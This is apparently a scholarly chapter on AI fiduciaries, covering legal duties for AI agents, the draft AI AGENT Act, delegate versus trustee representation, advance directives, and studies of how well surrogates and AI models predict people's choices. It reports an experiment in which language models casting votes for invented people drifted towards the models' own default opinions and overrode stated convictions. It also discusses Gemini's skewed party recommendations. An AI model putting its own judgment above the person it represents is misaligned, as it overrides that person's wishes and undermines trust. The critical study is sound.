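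Marks, in *AI Fiduciaries and the Law*, thinks the proposal failed because platforms were the wrong target. Fiduciary law has always required a defined purpose, a real delegation of power and a person whose trust makes them vulnerable. A social network has these only weakly, if at all. Its users do not ask it to carry out a task for them, and it serves millions of people whose interests conflict. AI systems are different because companies market them as advisers, therapists, agents and companions, so users give them tasks and confide in them.

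This explains why the idea fitted platforms badly, but perhaps not why Congress ignored it. Goodman notes that Congress also passed none of the rival proposals for regulating platforms, including some unrelated to fiduciaries. Congress could ignore an AI version too, even if it fitted the doctrine perfectly.

### A duty that courts could find in the facts

Marks's answer relies on common-law judges rather than Congress. They already find fiduciary relationships outside the standard categories, as the Texas court did in *Adickes*. For an AI system, a court would ask how the company designed and marketed it, how it described itself in conversation, and how users relied on it. If those facts made the relationship fiduciary, the deployer would owe loyalty, care and confidentiality within the role the system had taken on. A company running a medical chatbot would therefore not owe users all of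 a doctor's obligations.

The proposal builds on work by Ian Ayres and Balkin, who describe AI systems as "risky agents without intentions". Since a program has no state of mind for a court to examine, they would judge it by objective standards, including fiduciary standards where it does a fiduciary's work. Courts would then avoid the odd question of whether a program acted in good faith. Marks accepts this, but argues that Ayres and Balkin assume an answer to the prior question of when a relationship becomes fiduciary.

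Lange derives a similar answer from fiduciary theory, under which duties arise when one party undertakes to act in another's interest and the other reasonably relies on that undertaking. A developer can undertake this by building an assistant that expresses concern for the user, remembers her affairs and invites her to depend on it. Where several companies are involved, each company's duties depend on what it controls. Whoever sets the training objectives owes loyalty in setting them, and whoever controls monitoring and updates owes care and good faith. This is the most direct answer to the several-masters problem, though a user would still have to find out which company controlled what.

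Good faith matters more here than in most fiduciary relationships. Lange imagines a developer who updates an assistant to resist its users' requests more often, believing this is good for them and knowing the company will lose business. The company announces the change in advance, but Lange still finds a breach, because the users never authorised the developer to remake the assistant according to the developer's view of what is good for them. A woman in a coma would be exposed to every such update and could not read the notice.

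Marks and Cheong's group disagree about disclaimers. Cheong's group wants builders to state plainly that their products are not fiduciaries, so that users do not expect protection they lack. Marks would not let boilerplate terms cancel the duty of a company that has cultivated its users' trust. Both positions are defensible, since a clear warning may prevent misplaced trust but one buried in the terms of service will not.

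The doubt that Genasci Smith and colleagues raise about direct control is a bigger problem for agency law than for Marks, whose test does not require an agency relationship. The more serious problem with the test is that users and companies would learn whether a duty existed for each product only after a loss and a lawsuit. The test also depends on trust. A woman who relied on her assistant for years before her stroke has a good claim, but a newborn whose guardian installs a system has never placed any trust in it. A court could look at the guardian's reliance instead. Lange expressly leaves cases of dependency unresolved.

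### Contract or product law alone

A company might argue that it owes users only what its terms promise. Easterbrook and Fischel, whom Lange cites, lend this some support because, like Sitkoff, they treat fiduciary duties as default terms of the parties' bargain. But their theory also supports a default duty of loyalty, since almost any user would have bargained for an agent that does not take money from sellers. The company can remove that default, though, because it drafts the contract. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) advises businesses to make their suppliers' contracts cover security, record-keeping and liability for AI agents. Unlike a business, a consumer usually cannot insist on such clauses and can only accept the company's terms.

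Contract is the weakest of the four answers for people who cannot act. An infant has agreed to nothing, and a patient in a coma cannot enforce what she agreed to. Neither can switch providers, which is the usual remedy for bad terms. A healthy adult who cannot keep up with her agent can switch, but she has little reason to if she never sees the $425 offer.

Others would leave everything to ordinary product law. They see an AI agent as a tool, and *Who Does Your AI Work For?* (Erickson, 2026) describes their objection that nobody expects loyalty from a car, a hammer or a stove. Product law does offer some protection. The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive makes producers liable for defects without proof of fault, and presumes some facts in favour of claimants who cannot examine how the product works. Product law also suits people who cannot consent, because someone hurt by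 a defective product can claim without having bought or trusted it.

Erickson replies that the companies that design and deploy the tool would owe the duty, and that the tool, unlike a hammer, gives personal advice across every part of someone's life. Product law is also a poor fit because it covers defects and false claims, while an agent that pays $450 has injured nobody and works as its maker intended. Genasci Smith and colleagues note that the FTC's 2024 cases against AI companies concerned exaggerated marketing, such as DoNotPay's claims about its AI lawyer. They think the FTC's power over unfair practices might also cover hidden steering, but the agency has yet to show how it will treat AI agents.

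### The AI AGENT Act

On June 29, 2026, Senator Mark Warner's office released a discussion draft of the *AI AGENT Act of 2026*, the most direct attempt so far to write such duties into federal law. It would let people appoint a "custodial user agent" to shop, manage accounts and handle content for them on online platforms with more than 50 million American customers or subscribers. The platforms would have to give the agent the same access as the user. Anyone who provides such an agent, even only for themselves, would have to register with the FTC.

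The draft never uses the words "loyalty" or "fiduciary", although Senator Mark Warner's office says in a summary that such agents must behave in a "fiduciary-like manner". It still imposes many of a fiduciary's duties. An agent may not benefit itself to the user's detriment, cause her foreseeable harm, or depart from her directions or reasonable expectations. It must act with the care of an ordinarily prudent person, keep records in real time and keep her data out of advertising. It may pass its authority to another company's system only with her express permission. No contract, terms of service or consent from the user can waive any of these duties.

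The drafting is less clear about who would be responsible for a breach. It places the duties on the agent, which is software. The provider must take reasonable measures to make its agents comply, and a "pattern or practice" of violations counts as the provider's own. It is uncertain whether the FTC could fine a provider for a single breach. The ban on self-benefit has a similar gap, because when an agent pays $450, the money goes to the seller and perhaps the provider, not to the agent. The user would have to rely on the clause about her reasonable expectations.

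The FTC would enforce the Act and would count each affected user as a separate violation when setting fines. The draft gives users no right to sue. Independent bodies could certify agents, and certified agents would be presumed to comply. A certifier could not get most of its revenue from any single provider, but all of its revenue could come from providers as a group. Goodman doubts that the FTC is still independent enough to enforce the Act, because the Supreme Court upheld the president's power to dismiss its commissioners in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026). It may also be hard to distinguish an agent's honest mistake about what a user wanted from favouritism.

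Senator Warner introduced the *AI AGENT Act of 2026* as S. 5051 on July 21, 2026, and the U.S. Senate's record shows that it was referred to the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation. It was pending there when the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine analysed it later that month. The firm notes that the bill does not settle when an agent's deal legally binds the user, or who pays if an agent told to book a good hotel picks one far more expensive than the user expected.

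The ban on waivers would protect the woman in the coma even if she had once accepted terms she never read. Little else in the draft suits someone in her position. A custodial user agent needs its user's express authorisation, which an infant cannot give, and the draft does not specify whether the woman's authorisation would remain valid after she lost capacity. The agent must show its records to the user on request, and the complaint procedure is for users, platforms and agents, with no mention of relatives. Someone who held her durable power of attorney could probably request the records and complain in her name. If she had appointed nobody, she would depend on the FTC and the certifiers to notice a problem, and she could not exercise her right to choose a different agent.

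## Following a person's wishes or serving their interests

A duty of loyalty determines whom a representative must serve, but not what the representative should do for that person. Suppose the woman in the coma once wrote to her sister that she would never sell her house. But in other messages she complained about the stairs and planned to move to a flat when she could no longer climb them. Her AI representative must now answer the buyer whose offer expires in ten days.

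If the software is instructed to obey her stated wishes, it refuses. If it must decide as she would have decided had she known about the stroke, it probably accepts. Lawyers call this second standard substituted judgment. Under the best-interests standard, the software must choose whatever is best for her, which might mean renting out the house until her doctors know whether she will recover.

The law usually ranks the three in that order, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Advance Directives and Substitute Decision-Making*. The first two rest on respect for a person's autonomy and the third on concern for her welfare. A decision-maker turns to best interests only for someone who was never able to decide, or whose values nobody knows. The holder of a durable power of attorney follows much the same order. Dresser's *Life, Death, and Incompetent Patients* traces substituted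 judgment to nineteenth-century property cases, in which courts used it to decide whether to pay money out of an incompetent person's estate.

A person's stated decision outranks even a highly accurate prediction of what they would decide. Funer and Hempeler (2026) give two reasons in *From inferring preferences to enabling choice*. A statement is direct evidence of what someone wanted, while software has to infer it from patterns in data. Making a decision also authorises others to act on it, which a prediction cannot do. Dworkin (1986), in *Autonomy and the Demented Self*, goes further and argues that a guess about what someone would have wanted is at most evidence of what is good for them. On that view, an AI system that imitated the woman perfectly and sold her house would still have made the decision itself. Her email to her sister would hardly count as a decision either, since she was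 not thinking about a stroke when she wrote it.

### Burke's answer to Bristol

Political theorists draw a similar line between two kinds of representative. A delegate-style representative does what the represented person would choose, while a trustee-style representative acts on their own judgment of what is best. The term "trustee-style" comes from trust law but doesn't imply its rules. Obeying stated wishes and using substituted judgment are both delegate-style, and serving best interests is trustee-style.

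Edmund Burke gave the classic defence of the trustee style in his *Speech to the Electors of Bristol* in November 1774, after a fellow member of parliament for Bristol had spoken in favour of binding instructions from voters. Burke replied that a representative owes voters "not his industry only, but his judgment", and betrays them if he sacrifices that judgment to their opinion. He thought it made no sense for one group to deliberate and another to decide, perhaps three hundred miles from those who heard the arguments.

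That argument is stronger for an outmatched adult than it was for Bristol's voters, because she has no time to read the offers that her AI representative sees. But Burke also held that a member of parliament serves the whole nation and must oppose his voters' interest when it conflicts with the general good. A fiduciary who opposed the interest of the person it represents would breach the duty of loyalty. Bristol's voters could also replace Burke at the next election, while a woman in a coma cannot replace her representative.

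### A hundred invented voters

In *From Delegates to Trustees*, Fulay, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when a language model switches between following a person's wishes and serving their interests. They had OpenAI's GPT-4o write biographies of 100 imaginary Americans (39 Democrats, 36 Republicans and 25 independents). GPT-4o, the smaller GPT-4o mini, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet and smaller Claude Haiku then each cast votes on these people's behalf on 15 policies. Ten were contested, such as raising the minimum wage, and five were policies on which experts largely agree, such as requiring vaccination for schoolchildren. Each policy appeared in two opposite wordings.

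In the delegate-style condition, the model predicted how the person would vote. In the trustee-style condition, it scored from 0 to 100 how good a "yes" and a "no" would be for that person over time, and a formula turned the scores into a vote. Each model also voted with no voter in mind, on whether the policy would benefit society as a whole. Fulay and colleagues treat that vote as the model's default opinion.

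They used two formulas. The simpler one takes a short-term score S and a long-term score L for each option and combines them with a weight α (alpha) between 0 and 1:

U = αS + (1 − α)L

The representative votes "yes" if U is higher for "yes" than for "no", and otherwise votes "no". Suppose it is voting for the woman on a levy to rebuild her town's flood defences. "Yes" scores 30 in the short term, because she has to pay, and 80 in the long term. "No" scores 60 and 40. U is then 80 − 50α for "yes" and 40 + 20α for "no", and the two are equal when α is 4/7, about 0.57. With α at 0.5, "yes" wins 55 to 50. With α at 0.6, "no" wins 52 to 50.

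The woman and the levy are the same in both votes, so whoever sets the weight, such as the company that supplies the representative, decides the vote. If she set it herself while she was well, part of the trustee-style judgement would become an instruction from her.

The second formula divides the next thirty years into six five-year periods and scores each one:

U = u₀ + αu₁ + α²u₂ + α³u₃ + α⁴u₄ + α⁵u₅

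Here α has the opposite meaning. Setting α to 1 in the first formula ignores the long term, while in the second it counts the last five years as much as the first five. Suppose the scores for "yes" on the levy climb steadily from 30 to 80 over the six periods, and those for "no" fall steadily from 60 to 40. With α at 0.9, "no" wins by 58 to 35 under the first formula, but "yes" wins by about 243 to 240 under the second. Copying this setting from one system to the other would therefore reverse the woman's vote.

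### Drift towards the model's own opinion

On contested policies, trustee-style votes weighted towards the long term moved closer to the model's default opinion. Agreement with the default rose from 57% to 72% for Claude Sonnet and from 63% to 83% for GPT-4o, with smaller rises for the two smaller models. Average support for more immigration across the four models rose from 59% to 92%. Most of the movement came from Republican and poorer profiles, as the table shows.

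| Voter profiles | Votes matching the default, delegate-style | Votes matching the default, trustee-style |
|---|---|---|
| Republicans | 19% | 62% |
| Independents | 78% | 81% |
| Democrats | 92% | 86% |
| Income under $50,000 | 54% | 76% |
| Income over $100,000 | 73% | 78% |

On policies where experts agree, the same shift looked like an improvement. Support for restricting carbon emissions rose from 75% to nearly 100%. But the models' default opinions almost always matched the experts' on these policies, so a model that ignored the voter and gave its own opinion would have improved too. GPT-4o mini got worse on average, and its agreement with the experts fell from 64% to 3% on one wording of the tariff question.

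Some of the drift may accurately reflect people's interests, since a poorer voter probably does gain more from a public pension. One of the invented voters, Margaret, is a Republican in poor health who supports her daughter and grandchildren. GPT-4o predicted that she would vote against a universal pension because she believes in self-reliance. When it scored her welfare instead, "yes" got 85 and 90 and "no" got 50 and 40, so she would vote for the pension however the two scores are weighted. Her vote changed because the scores included her income and security but not her convictions, and time had nothing to do with it. Dworkin observes that people may knowingly act against their own interests, like a patient who gives up treatment so that someone else can have it. A representative that maximises welfare would overrule that patient.

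The drift is also a problem because the trustee-style votes were supposed to benefit one person, while the models' default opinions were about what would benefit society. Burke argued in his speech that a representative should put the general good ahead of his constituents' particular interests, but a fiduciary has to put the person it represents first.

GPT-4o made up the voters, so nobody could ask Margaret how she would really vote or whether she would approve of a representative overruling her. Fulay and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, which means the experiment measures how far the two styles diverge but not which one serves people better. The policies were all American, and the four models are old by the standards of late 2026. The larger model from each company shifted more than the smaller one, but two pairs are too few to predict what a current model would do.

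### The earlier self and the present self

Suppose a retired conductor wrote at sixty that if he ever developed dementia, he should live in the cheapest care home available and his savings should go to a music school. He despised the television and singalongs of care homes and thought such a life worthless. At eighty he has dementia and lives in a pleasant home that costs $90,000 a year. The singalong is the best part of his day, and he asks to stay. His savings can pay for the home or the gift, but not both. An AI fiduciary instructed to obey his stated wishes would still have to choose between what he wrote at sixty and what he asks for now.

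Dworkin would follow the document. One of his examples is a living will directing that a person's property go to charity instead of paying for their care. If we respect people's choices because they know their own interests best, the document is weak evidence of their interests once they have dementia, because nobody at sixty knows what dementia will be like. Dworkin thinks the better reason is that autonomy lets people shape a whole life, including how it ends, by their own values. On this view, someone who can no longer direct their life by a coherent set of values cannot cancel what they decided when they could.

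Dworkin tests this on a Jehovah's Witness who signs a refusal of blood transfusions and later begs for one. If he is of sound mind when he begs, he has changed his decision and should get the blood. If an accident has left him deranged, and he would be appalled after recovering to learn that he had been given blood, doctors should respect the refusal. Dworkin admits that this conclusion is austere for people who will never recover, and that we may be unable to refuse someone who pleads for his life, but he holds that giving in would violate the person's autonomy in such a case.

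Dworkin later distinguished experiential interests, such as enjoying a song, from critical interests in having what one cares about come true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates critical interests with a sailor who loved his wooden boat, which others can preserve for his sake after he dies. The conductor has an experiential interest in enjoying the singalong. He also still has a critical interest in his plan for the music school, even though he has forgotten it.

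Dresser replies that the conductor can no longer value his earlier choice, so he gains nothing when others honour it and may suffer for it. People revise their ideas of a good life after illness, but someone who has lost capacity cannot revise the document to match. A more radical version of the argument draws on the philosopher Derek Parfit's view that personal identity is a matter of degree. Parfit imagined a young Russian socialist who will inherit large estates. The young man signs a document that gives the land to the peasants and that only his wife can revoke. He makes her promise not to revoke it, even if he asks her to when he is older. If the older man is in effect somebody else, it is hard to see why the younger man's wishes should bind him.

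Dworkin accepts that many of these conclusions would not hold if identity did not survive dementia. But if the man in the care home is a different person from the conductor, it is unclear why he owns the conductor's savings, so the argument that identity is lost works against him when applied to property.

Dresser's practical evidence is harder to dismiss. In *Bioethical Issues of Aging II* (2004), the transcript of an American bioethics council's meeting, Dresser describes a study in which dialysis patients wrote instructions for their treatment if they developed advanced Alzheimer's disease. Only a third wanted their instructions followed strictly. Another third wanted their families and doctors to have some leeway, and the rest wanted the instructions ignored completely. *Personhood, Critical Interests, and the Moral Imperative of Advance Directives*, a defence of Dworkin, replies that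 people constantly make binding choices without knowing how things will turn out. That is a fair answer to the claim that ignorance makes a directive worthless, but it doesn't address the finding that many people never meant their directives to be binding. A representative could avoid part of the problem by asking its principal, while she is well, how strictly to follow her instructions.

The philosopher Agnieszka Jaworska offers a middle position, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Someone with dementia may still value things, such as family ties or helping others, even if he is too confused to act on those values. Jaworska argues that as long as he can value things, his present interests have authority, and the people around him should help him act on them. If the conductor has made friends at the home and cares what happens to them, his savings should pay for him to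 stay. This seems the best of the three tests for a decision about money, because people who see him every week could apply it.

The choice of training data for an AI system could settle the dispute without anyone noticing there was one. A system trained on the conductor's old letters will act on what he wanted at sixty, while one that learns from his requests and moods in the care home will act on what he wants at eighty.

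### A child and a spendthrift

An eight-year-old inherits $200,000 and begs to spend $40,000 of it on a year at a dance school. Her representative cannot use substituted judgment, because she has never made an adult decision from which to infer this one, and must instead consider her best interests. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy rejects as too narrow the common view that best interests are whatever a reasonable person would want. Dancing may matter a great deal to this child, and much of what is good for people is getting what they care about. But her wish cannot be decisive, because a child may not realise that what she wants would destroy other things she values. The representative should also leave her enough money to change her mind at eighteen.

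An infant does not yet care about anything in this way, so only general goods such as health, comfort and education are left. The danger is that somebody invents a point of view for the child. In *Superintendent of Belchertown State School v. Saikewicz* (1977), a Massachusetts court allowed doctors to withhold chemotherapy from a 67-year-old man who had been severely intellectually disabled from birth, on the ground that he would have refused it if competent. Dresser points out that there was no evidence of any such preference, and that the court had really judged what was best for him. A language model asked what a newborn would want done with an inheritance could easily produce a fluent answer that might reflect only the model's default opinions.

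The spendthrift has made many choices in the past, most of them bad. He buys vintage motorcycles, lends money to friends who never repay it, and signs a durable power of attorney naming his sister, who manages his accounts with an AI system. While he has capacity, she may warn him but must follow his instructions. As Dworkin notes, competent adults are free to make poor investments as long as nobody deceives them.

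A man who used to buy motorcycles and lend money to his oldest friend has lost capacity, and his sister now decides for him. A system that copied his past behaviour would keep buying motorcycles he cannot ride. That would be a mistake even under substituted judgment, which requires his sister to work out what he would decide in his present circumstances, with no wages and large bills for care. He would probably stop buying motorcycles, but he might well want to keep lending to his friend. His sister would refuse the loan under the best-interests standard but make it under substituted judgment, provided he could still afford his care. Making the loan seems right, because his loss of capacity doesn't give other people a reason to start correcting his character.

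Suppose he had also written that nobody should let him spend more than $2,000 a month, even if he asked. By Dworkin's reasoning about the Jehovah's Witness, he can cancel the limit while he has capacity, however foolish his reasons, but not once he has lost capacity.

### Support instead of substitution

Article 12 of the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities recognises that disabled people have the same legal capacity as everyone else in all aspects of life, and requires states to give them the support they need to use it. The UN Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, which monitors the convention, takes this to mean that guardianship, in which somebody else makes the decisions, must end. Its *General comment No. 1* (2014) distinguishes mental capacity, which is skill at making decisions, from legal capacity, which is the power to hold rights and exercise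 them. The committee holds that weak decision-making skills never justify taking away a person's legal capacity.

Under supported decision-making, the disabled person decides. A supporter may explain a bank's letter, help the person communicate or help carry out the choice, and the person can dismiss the supporter at any time. The committee applies this approach to money and property as well as medicine, and insists that people have a right to take risks and make mistakes. If an adult's wishes remain unknown after significant efforts, others must act on the "best interpretation of will and preferences" instead of the person's best interests. For disabled children, however, the convention keeps best interests as a primary consideration.

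The committee originally defined a substitute regime as one in which the law takes away a person's legal capacity, someone else can appoint the decision-maker against the person's will, and the decision-maker follows the person's supposed best interests. Because the definition required all three features, a guardian who followed the ward's own wishes could claim to fall outside it. *General comment No. 1, Corrigendum* (2018) changed "and" to "or", so any one of the three is now enough. A durable power of attorney fares better than guardianship because the principal chooses the agent. But the committee objects to directives that take effect when someone assesses the person as lacking mental capacity, as some durable powers do.

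Few governments have gone as far as the committee wants. In 2025, it told Finland and Canada to eliminate substitute decision-making and urged the European Union to press its member states to replace it (International Disability Alliance, *IDA's Compilation of CRPD Committee's Concluding Observations*, 2025).

The conductor's case shows the appeal of the committee's approach. He cannot manage his savings, but he can say where he wants to live, and a supporter would help him stay there. Software could be good at this work because it can put a contract into simpler words, explain it as many times as he likes, and record what he chooses. For an outmatched adult, support would mean helping her choose the rules her agent follows, such as how much weight it gives to the long term.

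Supported decision-making works least well for the woman in the coma, who has no present choice to support. Her representative would have to interpret her past to work out what she wanted, which looks much like substituted judgment. The Australian Law Reform Commission classes both substituted judgment and best interests as forms of substitute decision-making. Skowron, a legal scholar, complains that the committee has said little about what the "best interpretation" is, and warns against assuming that "best" means "true". A representative could accurately describe both the conductor's old document and his present request, for example, and still not know which to follow.

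A harder objection concerns people who can express a wish but cannot foresee its consequences. The committee's safeguards against undue influence cover deception and manipulation, so they apply if a swindler persuades the conductor to hand over his savings. They do not apply if he decides on his own to give the money to a stranger he likes, even though he may lose his place in the home as a result. The committee would call this his right to make mistakes. A competent adult who makes that mistake usually understands it afterwards and can try to recover, but the conductor may be able to do neither. There is a good case for letting someone else stop a gift of that size while leaving smaller choices to him, although the committee would count overruling even one decision as substitution.

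Supporters can also decide for people without appearing to, by choosing which options to mention and how to describe them. Article 12 therefore requires safeguards that keep support free of conflicts of interest and undue influence, with regular review by an independent authority or court. A commercial assistant that took payments from sellers would not meet this requirement, even if the person made every final choice.

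## How well software predicts what a person would decide

To decide as the woman in the coma would have decided, a representative must predict her decision. Relatives usually make such predictions now, so their accuracy is the natural benchmark for software. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2006) pooled 16 studies covering 2,595 pairs of a patient and the surrogate who would decide for that patient. Researchers asked the patients whether they would want treatments such as resuscitation or a ventilator if they had various imaginary illnesses, then asked the surrogates to predict the answers. The surrogates were right 68% of the time. Surrogates whom the patients had chosen did no better than next of kin appointed by default, and earlier conversations about treatment did not improve accuracy.

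### Relatives against chance

Later papers describe this record differently. Prince, Wilkinson and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and medical futility*, put the error rate at between a third and a half. Balch, Chatham and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting patient reported outcome measures*, write that estranged relatives, friends and court-appointed surrogates often do no better than chance. The 2006 review does not support that claim for relatives in general, because they did better than the 50% expected from guessing on yes-or-no questions.

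But a coin is too easy to beat when most patients want the same thing. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers: informed consent in hypothetical acute stroke scenarios* reports on 200 pairs. One question was whether the patient would want a clot-dissolving drug or no treatment, and surrogates predicted 96% of the answers correctly. Since 195 of the 200 patients wanted the drug, a stranger who said "yes" for everyone would have scored 97.5%. Researchers correct for this with a statistic called kappa:

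κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often the surrogates would have matched the patients if they had given the same number of yeses and noes at random. Here it is about 0.951, so kappa is (0.96 − 0.951) / (1 − 0.951), or about 0.18, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Over all four questions in the study, the surrogates agreed with the patients 76.5% of the time, but kappa never rose above 0.18. Their agreement came mostly from knowing what most people want, since they knew very little about how their own relative differed.

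Results also vary widely between studies. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*, a review, found a median agreement of 71%, ranging from 33% to 100%. It includes a 1994 study in which surrogates who had discussed the patient's preferences were markedly more accurate, so the 2006 finding about conversations may not hold everywhere.

### Predicting from the population

If relatives mostly know what people in general want, a computer could supply the same knowledge from surveys. This is the idea behind the patient preference predictor. A doctor enters the patient's condition and characteristics, such as age, education and religion, and the program gives the share of similar people who would want the treatment.

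Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (*How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*, 2007) tested a very crude version that applied one rule to everybody, regardless of the patient's characteristics. The rule predicted that a patient would want life-saving treatment if it offered at least a 1% chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate afterwards, and would otherwise refuse. The rule was right in 78.5% of cases, and surrogates facing the same scenarios were right in 78.4%. Both scores are higher than 68% probably because these scenarios were easier than the ones left out. The rule is bound to fail people with unusual wishes. In one national survey the paper cites, 75% of adults would not want to be kept alive in a coma with no chance of recovery, but the rule predicts refusal even for those who would.

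In *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction*, Starke, Schopp and colleagues (2025) built the first machine-learning predictor of this kind. They used survey data from 1,811 older Swiss people to predict whether each person would want resuscitation if their heart and breathing stopped. One model used only demographic data, another used the kind of data found in electronic health records, and a third added richer information about what the person cared about. The researchers repeatedly trained the models on four fifths of the people and tested them on the remaining fifth. All three models did better than the participants' own partners, and the best accuracy was 70.6%. However, none of the participants was an incapacitated patient whose treatment depended on the result.

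### A model trained on one person's writing

Critics of these predictors object that a patient deserves a decision based on her own values rather than those of people who resemble her. In response, a group led by the bioethicist Brian Earp proposed the personalised patient preference predictor, or P4. Developers would take a language model already trained on general text and train it further on one person's emails, posts, medical records and perhaps interviews. This step, called fine-tuning, makes the model's output more like that person's writing. Doctors could then ask it which treatment she would want.

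Nobody had finished and tested a P4 by April 2026, when Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues defended the idea in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*. They count the Swiss predictor as a similar prototype, but it learned from survey answers and used no language model.

Their other main evidence is a study of 1,052 people who each gave a two-hour interview. Researchers gave the interviews to a language model and had it answer a long social survey as each person would. Earp and colleagues report a score of about 85% and suggest that a P4 this accurate would be much better than most human surrogates. The comparison is misleading because the 85% is relative to how consistently people repeated their own answers two weeks later. If people repeat 80% of their answers, a model that scores 85% on this scale matches 68% of their original answers, the same as the figure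 for relatives. The survey questions also differ from medical ones, so the two numbers should not be ranked.

### Marchegiani's dilemma

Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, argues that a P4 fails whatever the person's record contains. In one example, Alice is unconscious after a car crash, and if life support saves her she will be completely paralysed. A month earlier, she wrote in a chat with a close friend that she could think of nothing worse than complete paralysis. A P4 trained on her messages would probably predict that she would refuse life support, but her family could learn that from the chat itself. They would also learn more from the chat, because fine-tuning does not preserve when she wrote something, to whom, or whether she was joking.

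Suppose instead that Alice never wrote about illness, religion or related values. The P4 still produces an answer, but from patterns in other people's writing. That answer is no more personal than a demographic prediction, though her family may well believe it reflects her own views.

Marchegiani thinks a mixed record is the most realistic case. For most of her life Alice belonged to a church that considers it a sin to withdraw life support from paralysed people, and she often said so to her family. Recently she told a friend that she was losing her faith. Fine-tuning gives more weight to views that appear more often, so the P4 would probably repeat the older view.

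Marchegiani would replace the P4 with a search tool, the Patient Preference Retriever. It finds passages for and against a treatment and shows them word for word, with dates and sources. The family and doctors then decide. The tool could expose an affair or a friend's secrets, so Marchegiani suggests that someone bound by confidentiality might read the results first. The passages may also mislead, even those from medical records, which Earp's group proposed giving more weight than social media. *End-of-life decision-making in very old critically ill patients* cites a study in which patients' stated wishes matched the orders in their medical records only 30.2% of the time.

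Earlier critics had raised part of this argument, warning that a P4 might fall back on the views built into the general model. Earp and colleagues had already replied that this depends on technical choices, such as how much of the model the developers retrain and how many times they train it on the person's data, and that only experiments can settle it. They added that a P4 could give reasons, and imagined one citing a 1990 email in which a man wrote that he would never want to be kept alive if he could not communicate. A search would have found the same email, so the example supports Marchegiani's argument.

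Even so, the weaker of Marchegiani's two premises is that a model is unnecessary whenever the record contains evidence. This is true when the evidence is a plain statement like Alice's chat. More often it consists of small clues, such as a remark about a neighbour's illness or the risks she took in her own treatment, and somebody has to weigh them. Relatives are not very good at that, and Marchegiani's case for the retriever includes no trial of whether they improve when they can read the passages. An AI fiduciary acting alone would also need a way to get from the passages to a decision. The premise about empty records is much harder to reject, because a prediction cannot be personal if nothing personal went into it. It might still be as accurate as a relative's guess, but an openly statistical predictor would do the same job without being presented as speaking for Alice.

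A system could combine the two designs by retrieving the dated passages, making a prediction from them, and showing both the passages and the prediction to whoever checks its work. If it found no passages, it would have to label its answer as a guess based on population data.

### Brazilian voters

Political choices are easier to test than medical ones because healthy volunteers make them all the time. Gudiño, Grandi and Hidalgo (2024), in *Large Language Models (LLMs) as Agents for Augmented Democracy*, used data from a website on which 267 volunteers made 8,719 choices between pairs of policies during Brazil's 2022 presidential election. The 67 policies came from the candidates' programmes. The researchers fine-tuned six language models on half the volunteers and tested them on the other half. For each person in the test, a model received only facts such as age, sex, education, location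 and political leaning, so it was a population predictor.

LLaMA-2 predicted 76.7% of the choices correctly, GPT-3.5 Turbo 70.4%, Mistral 69.4% and Falcon 69.3%. The researchers compared the models with a "bundle rule", under which people always prefer policies from the candidate who shares their leaning, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva for left-wing voters and Jair Bolsonaro for conservatives. The models beat the rule in 21 of 24 comparisons. For example, when left-wing volunteers chose a policy from Lula's programme, every model predicted at least 80% of the choices, against 71% for the rule. When both policies came from the same candidate, the rule could make no prediction, but the models got between 65% and 77% right.

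Accuracy differed between groups, as the table shows.

| Groups compared | Whose choices the models predicted better |
|---|---|
| Political leaning | Liberals, in all six models |
| Education | College-educated people, in all six models |
| Age | Younger people, in three models; no clear difference in the others |
| Sex | Women in three models, men in two; no clear difference in one |

The researchers retrained the models on equal numbers of volunteers from each group before comparing them, so the larger number of liberals among the volunteers does not fully explain the gaps. A representative built this way would serve a liberal graduate better than a conservative who left school early, and neither would be likely to notice.

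The models were also unstable. For most of them, including LLaMA-2, swapping the order of the two policies often changed the answer in more than 30% of pairs. All six models are now several generations old, so these results are weak evidence of how accurate a current model would be. The testing method is still useful, especially the comparison with a simple rule.

### Voting advice from Gemini

In *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?* (November 2026), Atkinson and Saproza gave a much newer model, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, the views of 6,022 Germans who had voted in the 2025 federal election. Each respondent had stated a position from 1 to 11 on taxes and public services, immigration, and climate policy, and had rated each issue's importance from 1 to 5. The model had to say which party each person should vote for. This differs from predicting a vote, but a representative that votes on someone's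 behalf would need to do something similar.

The researchers scored the advice with a formula that resembles those in established voting-advice websites:

Congruence = −(w₁|x₁ − z₁| + w₂|x₂ − z₂| + w₃|x₃ − z₃|)

Here x is the voter's position on an issue, z is the party's position according to political scientists, and w is the issue's importance to the voter. If a voter is at 9 on immigration and gives it an importance of 5, a party at 7 loses 10 points and a party at 4 loses 25. The best match is the party whose total is closest to zero.

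Gemini chose the best-matching party for just under 70% of respondents. If respondents had voted for Gemini's choice, just over half would have been closer to their party on these issues than they were with their actual vote, and about 12% would have been further away. The gains were largest for people with little education or interest in politics. Measured against the formula, Gemini made no more errors for less educated people than for others, unlike the Brazilian models.

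But its errors favoured some parties over others. It recommended the far-right AfD to 29% of respondents, while the formula recommended it to about 20% and 15% said they had voted for it. It recommended the far-left Die Linke to 2%, against 5% under the formula, and hardly ever recommended the BSW, a small party that is neither clearly left nor clearly right. Most of the extra AfD recommendations went to people whom the formula matched with the centre-right CDU/CSU or the FDP. When it did not recommend Die Linke to people whom the formula matched with that party, it mostly recommended the centre-left SPD instead.

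Atkinson and Saproza cannot tell why. The AfD may appear more often in the training data, or the model may place the parties differently from the experts. In the experiment by Fulay and colleagues, older models drifted towards supporting more immigration, so nobody can correct for such errors by assuming that they always lean the same way. The formula doesn't fully capture what voters want, since people also care about candidates, past conduct and dozens of issues that the survey left out.

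### Calibration

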